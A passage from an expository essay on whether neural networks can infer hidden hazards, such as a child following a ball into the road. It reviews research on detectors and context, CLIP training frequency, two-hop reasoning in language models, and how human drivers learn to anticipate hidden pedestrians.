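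They then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures and compared what the detector found before and after. By a fairly loose standard, the results for the original objects changed at 20.6 per cent of positions. The figure was 4.5 per cent when the pasted object covered none of the originals, so much of the effect came from the pasted object hiding them. These figures don't include failures to detect the pasted object.

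An unfamiliar combination is only one possible explanation for the errors. Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges, and Rosenfeld and colleagues got similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same picture, which put no new objects together. Their test of another detector gave clearer evidence that surroundings matter. It labelled a partly visible cat a zebra, and still did so when they blanked out everything outside the box around the cat. When they also blanked out the background inside the box, it labelled the cat correctly. With random noise outside the box, it labelled the cat a dog.

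### Tests of newer models

New sites are still difficult for camera-trap networks. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) predicts that almost any model will lose some accuracy at a new site, and *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) calls the problem persistent. Many systems now use one network to find the animal and crop the image, and another to identify the local species. This division fits Beery and colleagues' results. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the ability to find animals carries over well between places, so the first network can be used anywhere.

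Researchers have tested CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, on a dataset called CounterAnimals. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on grass (*SwordBench*, 2026). *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model tested did more than 5 per cent worse in the uncommon surroundings. Two large models still had gaps of around 10 and 6 per cent when a method isolated the animal from its background, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the gaps mainly to changes in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar animals.

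*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was less easily misled by such correlations than linear classifiers were, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

Vision-language models still miss objects in unexpected settings and report absent objects that would suit the scene. *ORIC* (2025) found both mistakes in 18 of these models and two object detectors. Its questions targeted difficult cases, such as a large vehicle at a baseball field, so the results don't show how often these mistakes occur in ordinary use.

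Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 questions about images in which some feature suggests a wrong answer. In one type, a nearby lake leads a model to say a person is wet. Most concern other shortcuts, such as taking someone walking with ski poles to be skiing. The best of 15 models got 37.9 per cent right, less than the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. The scores exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose the questions from those that GPT-4o, one of the models, had got wrong.

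They also generated new images with the same misleading features. The best model on these was o4-mini, which had not been used to choose the questions. It got 51.5 per cent right, compared with 82.0 per cent on ordinary questions from the same sources. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. Asking it to write out its reasoning first (chain of thought) raised the score only to 25.0 per cent.

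Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. However, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that large vision-language models may still rely on the background when the object is absent or unclear, and points to training images in which objects repeatedly appear in their usual settings.

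### What the pretraining images contain

Developers trained several versions of CLIP on public collections, so researchers can count what those versions saw. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections of captioned images. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The relationship was roughly

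$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of training images containing the concept. Each tenfold increase in images therefore adds the same amount. If $b$ were 10 percentage points, a concept with 1,000 images would need 10,000 to gain 10 points and 100,000 to gain 20.

The trend persisted after the researchers cut the training set from 200 million images to 150 million by removing those most similar to the test images. It is still a correlation, and common things may be easier to recognise for other reasons. Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training images. On 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, although the gap seemed to narrow with larger models. Balls and roads are common in web images, so a shortage of training examples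 is more likely to affect unusual precursors, such as a dog trailing its lead.

A follow-up study, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), tested CLIP on photographs whose objects had all occurred in its training data, but never all together. Given a caption, the model ranked the correct photograph in its top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse on the new combinations when it had to find the caption for a photograph.

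The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success, so the rarer object limits performance. For two objects that appear in $f_1$ and $f_2$ images, this mean is $\sqrt{f_1f_2}$. A pair with a million images of one object and 100 of the other therefore has the same mean as a pair with 10,000 of each.

This is good evidence that CLIP could recognise a ball on a road without having seen one there, but the test was fairly easy. A photograph of a ball, a dog and a bench counted as new if the three had never appeared together, even if every pair had. Some combinations may not have been new, because an object counted as present only if both the caption and an automatic tagger included it. A model can also find the right photograph by checking for each object separately, without considering how they relate.

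In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained their own CLIP models so that they could control the training data. They used images of objects in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, but left some objects out of the training sketches. They then tested the models on sketches of those objects.

| Training data | Accuracy on the left-out sketches |
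|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of some of the possible answers | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

More varied styles helped, even without sketches. Adding sketches of some of the possible answers made the result slightly worse, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate sketches with those answers. When they used sketches of other objects instead, this shortcut no longer led to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose. A driving network could learn a similar shortcut and label a ball as a cone or a box if those are the only small objects on roads in its training data.

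The models failed almost completely on very simple line drawings when training had not included drawings of the same objects. One model recognised only 1.7 per cent of the drawings in that case, compared with 50.7 per cent when training had included such drawings. Kempf and colleagues found that the units the model used for these drawings overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so it was less able to use what it had learned from photographs of a dog to recognise a drawing of one. Making the final representations of drawings and photographs more alike did not help.

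Kempf and colleagues' models may have performed worse than those in the retrieval test because drawing an object changes its appearance far more than putting it next to another object does. In daylight, a ball looks much the same on a road as on a lawn, but at night, in headlights, its appearance changes more and recognition may be less reliable.

### When the surroundings are good evidence

Rosenfeld and colleagues note that surroundings can also help a detector identify an object that is small or partly hidden, and a ball far down the road is often both. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can be useful too. If the dominant feature is also reliable in new data, ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning accidental details.

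How reliable context is depends on where people use the network. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on new sites doesn't match the needs of ecologists, who often run cameras at the same site for a long time. For them, it is useful to know which animals usually pass a particular bush.

To stop a model with 7 billion weights from relying on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues trained it on generated images with misleading features. Its accuracy on questions with other misleading features rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14 per cent, apparently because some of what it had unlearned was useful.

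Bayes' rule gives the right balance between an object's appearance and its surroundings. Suppose a blurred round patch is 50 times more likely to appear where there is a ball than where there isn't, and that one such place in 20 on a lawn has a ball, but only one in 1,000 on a road. The probability of a ball is then

$$\frac{50\times\frac{1}{19}}{1+50\times\frac{1}{19}}\approx 0.72$$

on the lawn, and by the same calculation about 0.05 on the road. It is therefore correct to be less certain about the patch on the road. In a clear view, the ball's appearance might be 100,000 times more likely with a ball than without one, and the probability on the road rises to 99 per cent. The grass detector's mistake is that it gives the same answer however clearly it can see the ball.

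A driving network also needs the surroundings to judge the danger. If it discarded all information about place, its output would be the same for a ball on a road and a ball in a park, and it could not infer that a child may run in front of the car.

Engineers could correct a reliance on grass by pasting balls onto random backgrounds and training the network to label them all "ball", so that grass no longer predicts the label. But if they also gave every pasted image the same danger label, the network would learn that the place doesn't affect the danger. To check for both errors, they could test the network on the same ball on a road and on a lawn far from traffic, and see whether the label stays the same and the estimated danger is higher on the road.

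## Text experiments on recombining words and chaining separate facts

A network may have to combine facts it learned in different places to expect a child to follow a ball. Text suits experiments on this better than pictures because an experimenter can put two facts in separate documents and then ask a question that needs both. Researchers began by testing an easier skill, using a familiar word in a new kind of sentence.

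### A familiar verb in a new command

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command in simple English and writes the matching actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, training includes many commands with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" occurs only by itself, with the answer JUMP. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can easily answer JUMP JUMP.

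The standard networks of the time failed badly at this. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to real regularities in the training data, where JUMP never appears next to another action. A network that learns that JUMP always stands alone fits every training example but still gets "jump twice" wrong.

The same kinds of network got almost everything right when the test commands were a random sample of all commands, according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). They also did very poorly on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. In a follow-up, Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words that had all occurred in longer commands. The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks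 had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks, a type more common in image recognition, did better than the original ones, but the pattern of their errors did not suggest that they had mastered any single rule.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. The "jump" version is also unusually harsh, because a network that has seen "jump" in only one command has little evidence that it is a verb like "walk".

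A later test, COGS by Kim and Linzen (2020), used more natural sentences. Networks had to turn an English sentence into a formal description of its meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, they often made mistakes on sentences where it was the object.

Both tests measure the easier ability, which is like recognising a ball on a road, because none of their commands or sentences imply anything beyond what the words state.

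### Compositional codes in networks that fail on new combinations

Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said these failures occur because a network's internal codes have no parts to recombine. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence that these codes do have such parts, including in large language models.

If the code for a sentence were only the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same code. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for codes that multiply each word's vector by a vector for its position before adding the results. Suppose the vector for "cats" is $(1,2)$ and the one for "dogs" is $(3,1)$, while the subject position is $(1,0)$ and the object position is $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the code for "cats chase dogs" is

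$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the animals swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different codes, whereas a plain sum would be $(4,3)$ for both. The same method could distinguish a ball in the car's path from a ball in the car.

To find out whether real networks use such codes, the researchers fitted a formula of this kind to a network's internal vectors. They then replaced the vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answers. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The replacement changed accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on average. They could also edit one part of a code. When they moved "polite"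 from the object to the subject, for instance, the model usually behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

The codes also seem to be built systematically. The researchers fitted the formula without any lists containing certain pairs of word and position, such as C in third place, and it still predicted the network's vectors for most of the missing pairs much better than chance. The network itself, however, had trained on those pairs.

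A network with a compositional code could therefore still fail on combinations missing from its training data. McCoy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may organise the code only for combinations that occur in the training data. Their example is word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have moved that word's vector to the right place, and the sum would no longer work. Word2vec is a look-up table, so the example doesn't prove that larger networks have the same limitation. It does mean that an orderly code for familiar driving scenes is weak evidence about how a network will handle a ball on the road.

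### A question whose facts are in separate documents

Suppose one document says that Russ is married to Hay, and another says that Hay was born in a town called Showing. No document mentions Russ and Showing together. A model trained on both documents must then answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

Researchers call this a two-hop question. Hay, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. In the ball example, the bridge is the possible child, the intermediate variable used to solve the two-by-two table.

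A test of whether a model can chain separate facts has to use fictional people. A model that can name the wife of the singer of "Imagine" may have read a sentence that mentions both the song and Yoko Ono, just as it may have read that a child follows a ball.

It also matters whether the model can write before it answers. With chain of thought, it can write that Russ is married to Hay and then continue from the word "Hay". Without chain of thought, it has to find Hay and then Hay's birthplace in a single pass through its layers. A driving network that turns an image directly into a speed also has to do any such steps in a single pass.

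### Small networks that train long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small Transformers on questions of this form, with abstract symbols in place of names. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the network on all 40,000 facts. For 95 per cent of the facts, training also included some of the two-step conclusions that follow from them, about seven for each fact. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts.

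After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned more than 99 per cent of its training examples, but it was right on at most 9.2 per cent of new conclusions from the larger group of facts. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these conclusions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Improvement long after a network has memorised its training data is called grokking. On conclusions from the remaining 5 per cent of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

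Making the network larger or adding entities did not change this pattern, but the proportion of two-step conclusions in training affected how soon the network learned to chain the facts in the larger group. With 18 conclusions for each single fact, it reached 96.7 per cent before it had finished memorising.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by counting what the network has to store. Memorising everything requires storing the 40,000 single facts and about 270,000 conclusions, while chaining facts requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in all. A penalty on large weights during training slowly favours the solution that stores less.

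The need for two copies also explains why the network failed. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. In this network, the layers up to the fifth found the bridge, and the later layers used it to find the answer. A fact that serves as the last step must therefore be stored in the later layers, but training did not push the network to store a fact there unless it had been the last step of a chain. For the 5 per cent, the network correctly found the equivalent of Hay, but the later layers did not contain her birthplace.

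The same design succeeded when the task was to compare two facts, such as the ages of two people. The network could look up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed to store each age only once, and it correctly compared people whose ages it had seen only as single facts, never in comparisons.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left some people's ages out of training altogether. The training data compared these people only with others whose ages were given, and the network then had to compare the people whose ages were missing with one another. It got 99.3 per cent right, where guessing would give about 33 per cent. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had inferred most of the missing ages.

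This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for the ball case, because it shows that ordinary training can produce a variable that nobody labelled, and "child nearby" would be unlabelled in many driving recordings. But the conditions were favourable, since each person in a test question was involved in more than 50 training facts on average and the comparisons were always correct. A hundred examples of a ball on the road, with a child following in only five, would give a network much weaker evidence for a hidden variable.

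### Which fact needs practice

In Wang and colleagues' chaining test, both steps of every failed chain came from the 5 per cent, so either step could have caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using chains that mixed the two groups of facts. The results are below, with Russ and Hay in place of the symbols.

| | Training used Hay's birthplace in other chains | Training gave Hay's birthplace only as a single fact |
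|---|---|---|
| **Training used Russ's marriage in other chains** | solved | near chance |
| **Training gave Russ's marriage only as a single fact** | improved later in training | near chance |

The network could answer a chained question when the marriage had not been part of one in training, but it failed when the birthplace had not. To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined what the layers do when the network answers a question about a single fact, such as where Hay was born. The network has already found the answer by the fifth of its eight layers, and the remaining layers only convert it into an output, so they aren't trained to look up a fact from an internal code for Hay.

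Two remedies support this explanation. When the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as internal codes instead of words, accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially. They also built a looped network, which sends its internal codes through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that look up facts about a word also look up facts about the bridge, and the network generalised in all four cases. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing weights between layers can help.

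These results suggest that training data for the ball case should include drivers slowing down near school signs and ice-cream vans when no children are visible. To respond to the ball, a network has to infer that a child may be nearby, then infer danger from the child. If it learned the second step only from visible children, it may have stored that step in layers too early to use for a child it has only inferred. A network that learned to slow down for signs and vans by representing a possible child would already have learned to use the second step for inferred children. It would then only need to learn that a ball also suggests a child. However, the network could instead learn a separate rule for each sign and van. The experiments used small networks and symbols, so this is only a prediction for driving networks.

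Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same weakness with English sentences. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, which gave each person's birthday, university, closest friend and other details. The models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights did equally badly.

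The researchers then added training text that combined facts about only some of the people. They tried nine formats, and the table shows the accuracy on two-step questions for four of them.

| Added training text | People in the added text | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts again, as structured lists | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts in sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences that leave the friend out | 54% | 1% |
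| Combined facts in sentences and lists, both with and without the friend | 76% | 1% |

In the last case, the model still got 82 per cent of the single facts about the other people right. If it could have combined them, it should have answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1 or 2 per cent for everyone. Karmim and colleagues concluded that the models had learned associations about particular people from the added text, not a general way of combining facts.

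Karmim and colleagues' test is narrower than their title suggests. Each person's friend came from the same group as that person, so for people outside the added text, neither fact had been used in chaining. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model might have done better on a newly introduced person whose friend was in the added text, but Karmim and colleagues didn't test this.

Like the sentences that named the friend, nearly all road-safety advice includes the middle step, the child, as in "a ball may mean a child, so slow down". In these experiments, a model trained only on text that spelled out the middle step could not skip it when it answered.

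A much smaller change to the data can also help. Lin, Chen and Xu, in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), added examples that use a bridge entity as both the prompt and the answer, so that "Hay" leads to "Hay". In synthetic tests, this reliably let networks combine facts that they had never seen chained together. Without such examples, a network can learn to represent Hay differently as an answer than as the subject of a question, and then it fails to connect the two facts.

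### New facts for trained language models

Small networks trained from scratch might lack something that large language models gain from training on a wide range of text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on new facts.

The researchers invented 693 chains like the one about Russ and wrote 30 versions of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the models trained on both the single facts and the two-step questions, answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts. All four models could recall these facts and usually joined them correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

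One possible reason for the failure was that the models stored the facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage. But if storage were random, about half of the chains would be in the right order. The researchers forced Llama to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, and it still failed. Rewarding the model for representing the spouse internally didn't help either, because it learned to do this only for the chains in training.

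Llama answered some of the questions without written reasoning when the two facts appeared together, either always in the same training document or in the prompt alongside ten unrelated chains. Success after training on shared documents may not involve any chaining, since the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Training on shared documents is like reading a description of a child chasing a ball into traffic, rather than reading about balls and traffic separately.

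Language models can fail to chain two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting statements. A three-layer Transformer they trained on similar problems guessed for a long time, then quite suddenly reached 100 per cent accuracy, so even a small network can learn to ignore the distractions.

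In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues emphasised the complete failure to combine separately learned facts, which they called the two-hop curse. In the revised version, they warn against reading too much into this failure, because Llama had some success when only one of the two facts was new. For example, they taught it the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the older ones, such as who created Scala. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without written reasoning. That is less than a third of what perfect chaining would achieve, but no document could have contained the answers, so the model must have joined the facts itself.

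Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this and left it unexplained. Zhang and colleagues' later results offer a possible reason. Ordinary text often refers to a programming language indirectly, so a model may already have been trained to use the fact about the language's creator as the last step in a chain. It has had no such training with a birthplace it learned in fine-tuning.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined another part of the problem, how fine-tuning stores the first fact. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights learned new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan. They could repeat 97 to 100 per cent of these facts but answered only about 30 per cent of the questions that needed a second fact, such as who is the head of state of the person's country. They answered 51 to 55 per cent when the same chains used the original facts from their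 earlier training.

Fine-tuning had taught the models to answer with the word "Japan", but had barely moved their internal code for "the country she is a citizen of" towards the code they form when they read about Japan. When Shi replaced only the first code with the second, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent to 35–55 per cent, depending on the model. Training the models to make the codes match gave even better results.

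| Test, without written reasoning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With matching codes | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New citizenships and similar facts, three models | 30% | 62–71% | 51–54% with the models' original facts |
| The same, with a 14-billion-weight model | 38% | 78% | 61% with the model's original facts |
| Balesni and colleagues' half-new chains, Llama 3 8B | 17% | 49% | 67% when the question names the bridge |

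The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of these models. But the method requires someone to specify, for every new fact, which phrase stands for the bridge and what it should represent. In driving, this would mean training the network to represent the space behind a rolling ball the same way it represents a visible child. The engineer would have to supply the inference the network was supposed to make, and the network would treat a possible child as a certain one.

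### How far newer models have moved on

The strongest models of 2026 are much better at chaining facts without written reasoning than those in the experiments above. In informal trials with two dozen newly written questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often join four or five facts when it had to answer immediately. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed about two or three.

One question led from a city to its airport, then to the inventor the airport is named after, and finally to a chemical element. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did so 30 per cent of the time. When three more steps were needed to identify the city, Astra's accuracy fell to 20 per cent and Sol's to zero. Astra reportedly has a looped design, like the network that solved all of Zhang and colleagues' chains, and this may partly explain its lead.

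These trials contradict any claim that language models can't join facts internally. They were less strict than the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, who put the facts in separate documents and kept every combination out of training. The trials used questions about real places and people, so a model trained on text about all of them may be able to skip a step. The trials also show that a model can learn every fact in a chain and still fail as the chain gets longer.

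The chain from a ball to a child to danger has only two steps and relies only on common knowledge, so a strong language model should be able to make the connection without writing out the steps, even if it had never read the story about the ball. In Shi's tests, smaller models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are easier to fit in a car, succeeded only about half the time at joining facts they knew well.

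### Joining the facts in time

Written reasoning helps because it turns the bridge into a word. Once the model has written "Hay", it reads the word through its lowest layers. It can look up facts about Hay there in the usual way, so it no longer needs a second copy of the birthplace in higher layers or a special code for the spouse. A model that writes "a child may be following the ball" gets the same benefit.

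This takes time, because the model runs once for every word or piece of a word it writes. Suppose a car's computer needs 20 milliseconds for each piece, and the reasoning is 30 pieces long. The model then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its conclusion. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 8 metres in that time.

Writing out its reasoning also helps a model only if it finds the right facts. The question about Russ mentions a spouse and a birthplace, which indicates what to look up and in what order. A street scene contains dozens of objects and no question to indicate which ones matter. In Wang and colleagues' hardest comparison task, a model had to search thousands of facts for the few that mattered, with nothing in the wording to identify them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of that time, got 37.3 per cent right when it answered directly with a search tool, and 12.0 per cent when it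 wrote out its reasoning. Without the tool, it concluded in most of its written answers that the problem had no solution. The model is old and the ball requires far less searching, but the example shows that writing more does not by itself lead a model to the relevant fact.

A developer could avoid the delay by doing the reasoning before the car is on the road. A large model could take as long as it needed to label recorded scenes that might hide a child, and the developer could then train a fast driving network to slow down in those scenes. If Zhang and colleagues' results carry over, this would be most useful with many different precursors, because training would then repeat the step from a hidden child to danger often enough for the network to apply it to a precursor that the large model had never labelled.

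## How human drivers learn to anticipate hidden hazards

The ball-and-child example is based on the assumption that people make the inference easily, even if they have never seen a child chase a ball into traffic. Psychologists have studied how well drivers anticipate people they can't see, though the clue is usually a parked truck rather than a ball. New drivers are quite bad at this, but they improve with experience, and also after less than an hour of training.

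### Where a driver looks

Asking a driver what she expects to happen would itself suggest a hazard, so researchers track her eyes instead. Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher, in *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, describe a simulator in which the driver sits in a real car facing three screens, while a device on her head records where she is looking 60 times a second. In one scene, a truck stopped at the side of the road just before a pedestrian crossing hides part of the crossing. The driver passes the test if she looks towards the front edge of the truck, where somebody could step out. No pedestrian ever steps out, because the researchers didn't want drivers to become unusually watchful.

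The main study using this method, from 2005, had three groups of 24 drivers: novices aged 16 or 17, more experienced drivers in their late teens and twenties, and drivers aged 60 to 75. Fourteen scenes gave usable results. On average, the novices showed that they had recognised the risk 35.1 per cent of the time, the younger experienced drivers 50.3 per cent and the older drivers 66.2 per cent.

*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003), a conference version of the study, gives results for individual scenes. The table shows the share of drivers who looked at the right place in four of them.

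| Scene | Novices | Younger experienced drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked truck hides a crossing | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck waiting to turn hides oncoming cars | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Oncoming truck hides cars as the driver turns left | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Visible pedestrian is about to make the car ahead brake | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |

Novices looked at the visible pedestrian far more often than at any of the places that could hide something. They may have done so without inferring anything, since a person at the roadside attracts attention anyway. With only about 20 usable recordings per group, the differences between the two younger groups were reliable overall but too small to be reliable in any single scene.

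Pradhan and colleagues suggest that older drivers check risky places more often partly to make up for poorer vision and slower reactions, so their lead may reflect caution as well as experience. A glance is an imperfect sign of what a driver expects. She might look at the truck for some other reason, or notice its edge from the corner of her eye without looking directly at it. The researchers thought peripheral vision was unlikely to matter much, because people tend to look next at what they notice there.

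### When the clue is not the hazard itself

Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, sorted hazards by how they relate to their precursors. In a behavioural prediction hazard, the precursor is the same road user who later becomes the hazard, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who glances over her shoulder and then steps into the road. In an environmental prediction hazard, the precursor is part of the surroundings, such as a parked van with a pedestrian behind it. A ball on the road is more like the van, because the driver sees an object and has to expect a person.

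In a simulator study by Crundall and his colleagues, learner drivers took longer to look at hazards and were especially likely to miss those hidden by the surroundings. Even driving instructors looked fairly late at things that could hide a hazard, such as a parked van. This may have been sensible, since a parked van matters only once the car is close to it. Only the instructors changed speed when they spotted a hazard early, and only for some types of hazard.

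Eye movements can't show what a driver predicts, so Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, asked drivers directly. They watched videos filmed from a moving car until the screen went black just before a hazard appeared, then had to name the source of the hazard, say where it was and predict what would happen next. One experiment compared 15 novices with 15 experienced drivers on ten hazards of each type, and included ten clips without a hazard to discourage guessing.

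Overall, the experienced drivers scored 81.6 per cent and the novices 59.6 per cent, but most of the difference came from the environmental hazards. The following scores are rough estimates from Crundall's averages and test statistics.

| | Behavioural hazards | Environmental hazards |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 75% | 44% |
| **Experienced drivers** | 85% | 79% |

Both groups were students with an average age of just under 21, so maturity is unlikely to explain the difference. The experienced drivers had held a licence for only 3.4 years on average, compared with 0.9 for the novices. Ten clips of each type is a small sample, and the environmental clips may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the type of clue, although the experienced drivers found them almost as easy as the others.

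Crundall offers two explanations for the novices' difficulty. The first is that the link from a van to a pedestrian is less direct than the link from a pedestrian on the pavement to the same pedestrian in the road. The second is that novices may have met fewer environmental hazards, either because these are rarer or because British training and test materials concentrate on behavioural ones. If the second explanation is right, novices struggle because they have seen too few examples, much as a network does.

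In another of his experiments, 21 novices and 21 experienced drivers watched clips that ended at different moments. Accuracy across both groups was 88.1 per cent when the clips ended at the usual cut-off, but 56.9 per cent when they ended about 1.25 seconds earlier, as soon as the precursor appeared. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres in 1.25 seconds, so drivers must either act on weak evidence or lose much of their stopping distance.

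### Knowing something and using it in time

A 16-year-old driver knows that people cross at crossings and that she can't see through a truck. If she doesn't look for a pedestrian hidden by a truck at a crossing, it is probably more because she fails to apply this knowledge while driving than because she lacks it.

Two earlier experiments that Crundall cites support this. Experienced drivers did no better than inexperienced ones when the video froze before the hazard and the last frame stayed on the screen, but they did better when the screen went black. Crundall suggests that a frozen picture gives everyone time to find the clues and work out what they mean. However, these were separate studies, and one failure to find a difference is weak evidence that the groups were equally good.

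New drivers also report getting better at anticipating. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving*, interviewed 13 people aged 17 to 19 up to three times after they passed their test. At first, some felt that controlling the car left them too little attention for the road. Later, they said they could anticipate further ahead and apply what they had learned in one setting to others, sometimes without knowing which cues they were using. But people can misjudge their own skills, and Day and colleagues mention a small study that tested drivers one, five and nine months after getting their licence and found no substantial differences in hazard perception.

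Balesni and colleagues found a similar gap between learning facts and using them in language models, which often couldn't combine two facts they had learned without writing out the steps. The cause is probably different in new drivers, who are busy steering and changing gear.

### Training drivers where to look

The Risk Awareness and Perception Training program (RAPT), developed at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is meant to teach drivers to anticipate hidden hazards. In an early version, trainees saw diagrams of ten traffic scenes from above. They dragged yellow ovals to places that might hide something important and red circles to places a driver should keep watching. The program then explained what they had missed, for instance that a truck could be hiding a pedestrian. A later version showed photographs taken every few seconds from the driver's seat, and trainees clicked on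 the places where they would look.

Pradhan and colleagues tested the early version on high-school students who had held a learner's permit for one to five months. They assigned 12 students to the training and 12 to a comparison group, and had complete data for 11 in each. In the simulator, the trained students looked at the risky places 53.2 per cent of the time and the untrained students 29.6 per cent.

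To check whether the trained students were simply looking around more, the researchers compared how often the students looked to the right in scenes where a hazard could be hidden there with how often they did so on ordinary stretches of road.

| | Possible hazard on the right | Ordinary road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained** | 57.4% | 24.7% | 32.7 points |
| **Untrained** | 37.1% | 18.2% | 18.9 points |

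This is the human version of checking that a car slows for a rolling ball but not for everything unusual. Both groups looked to the right significantly more often when there was a reason to. The researchers concluded that training had taught the students to look when it mattered. The increase was 13.8 points larger in the trained group, but with 11 students per group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

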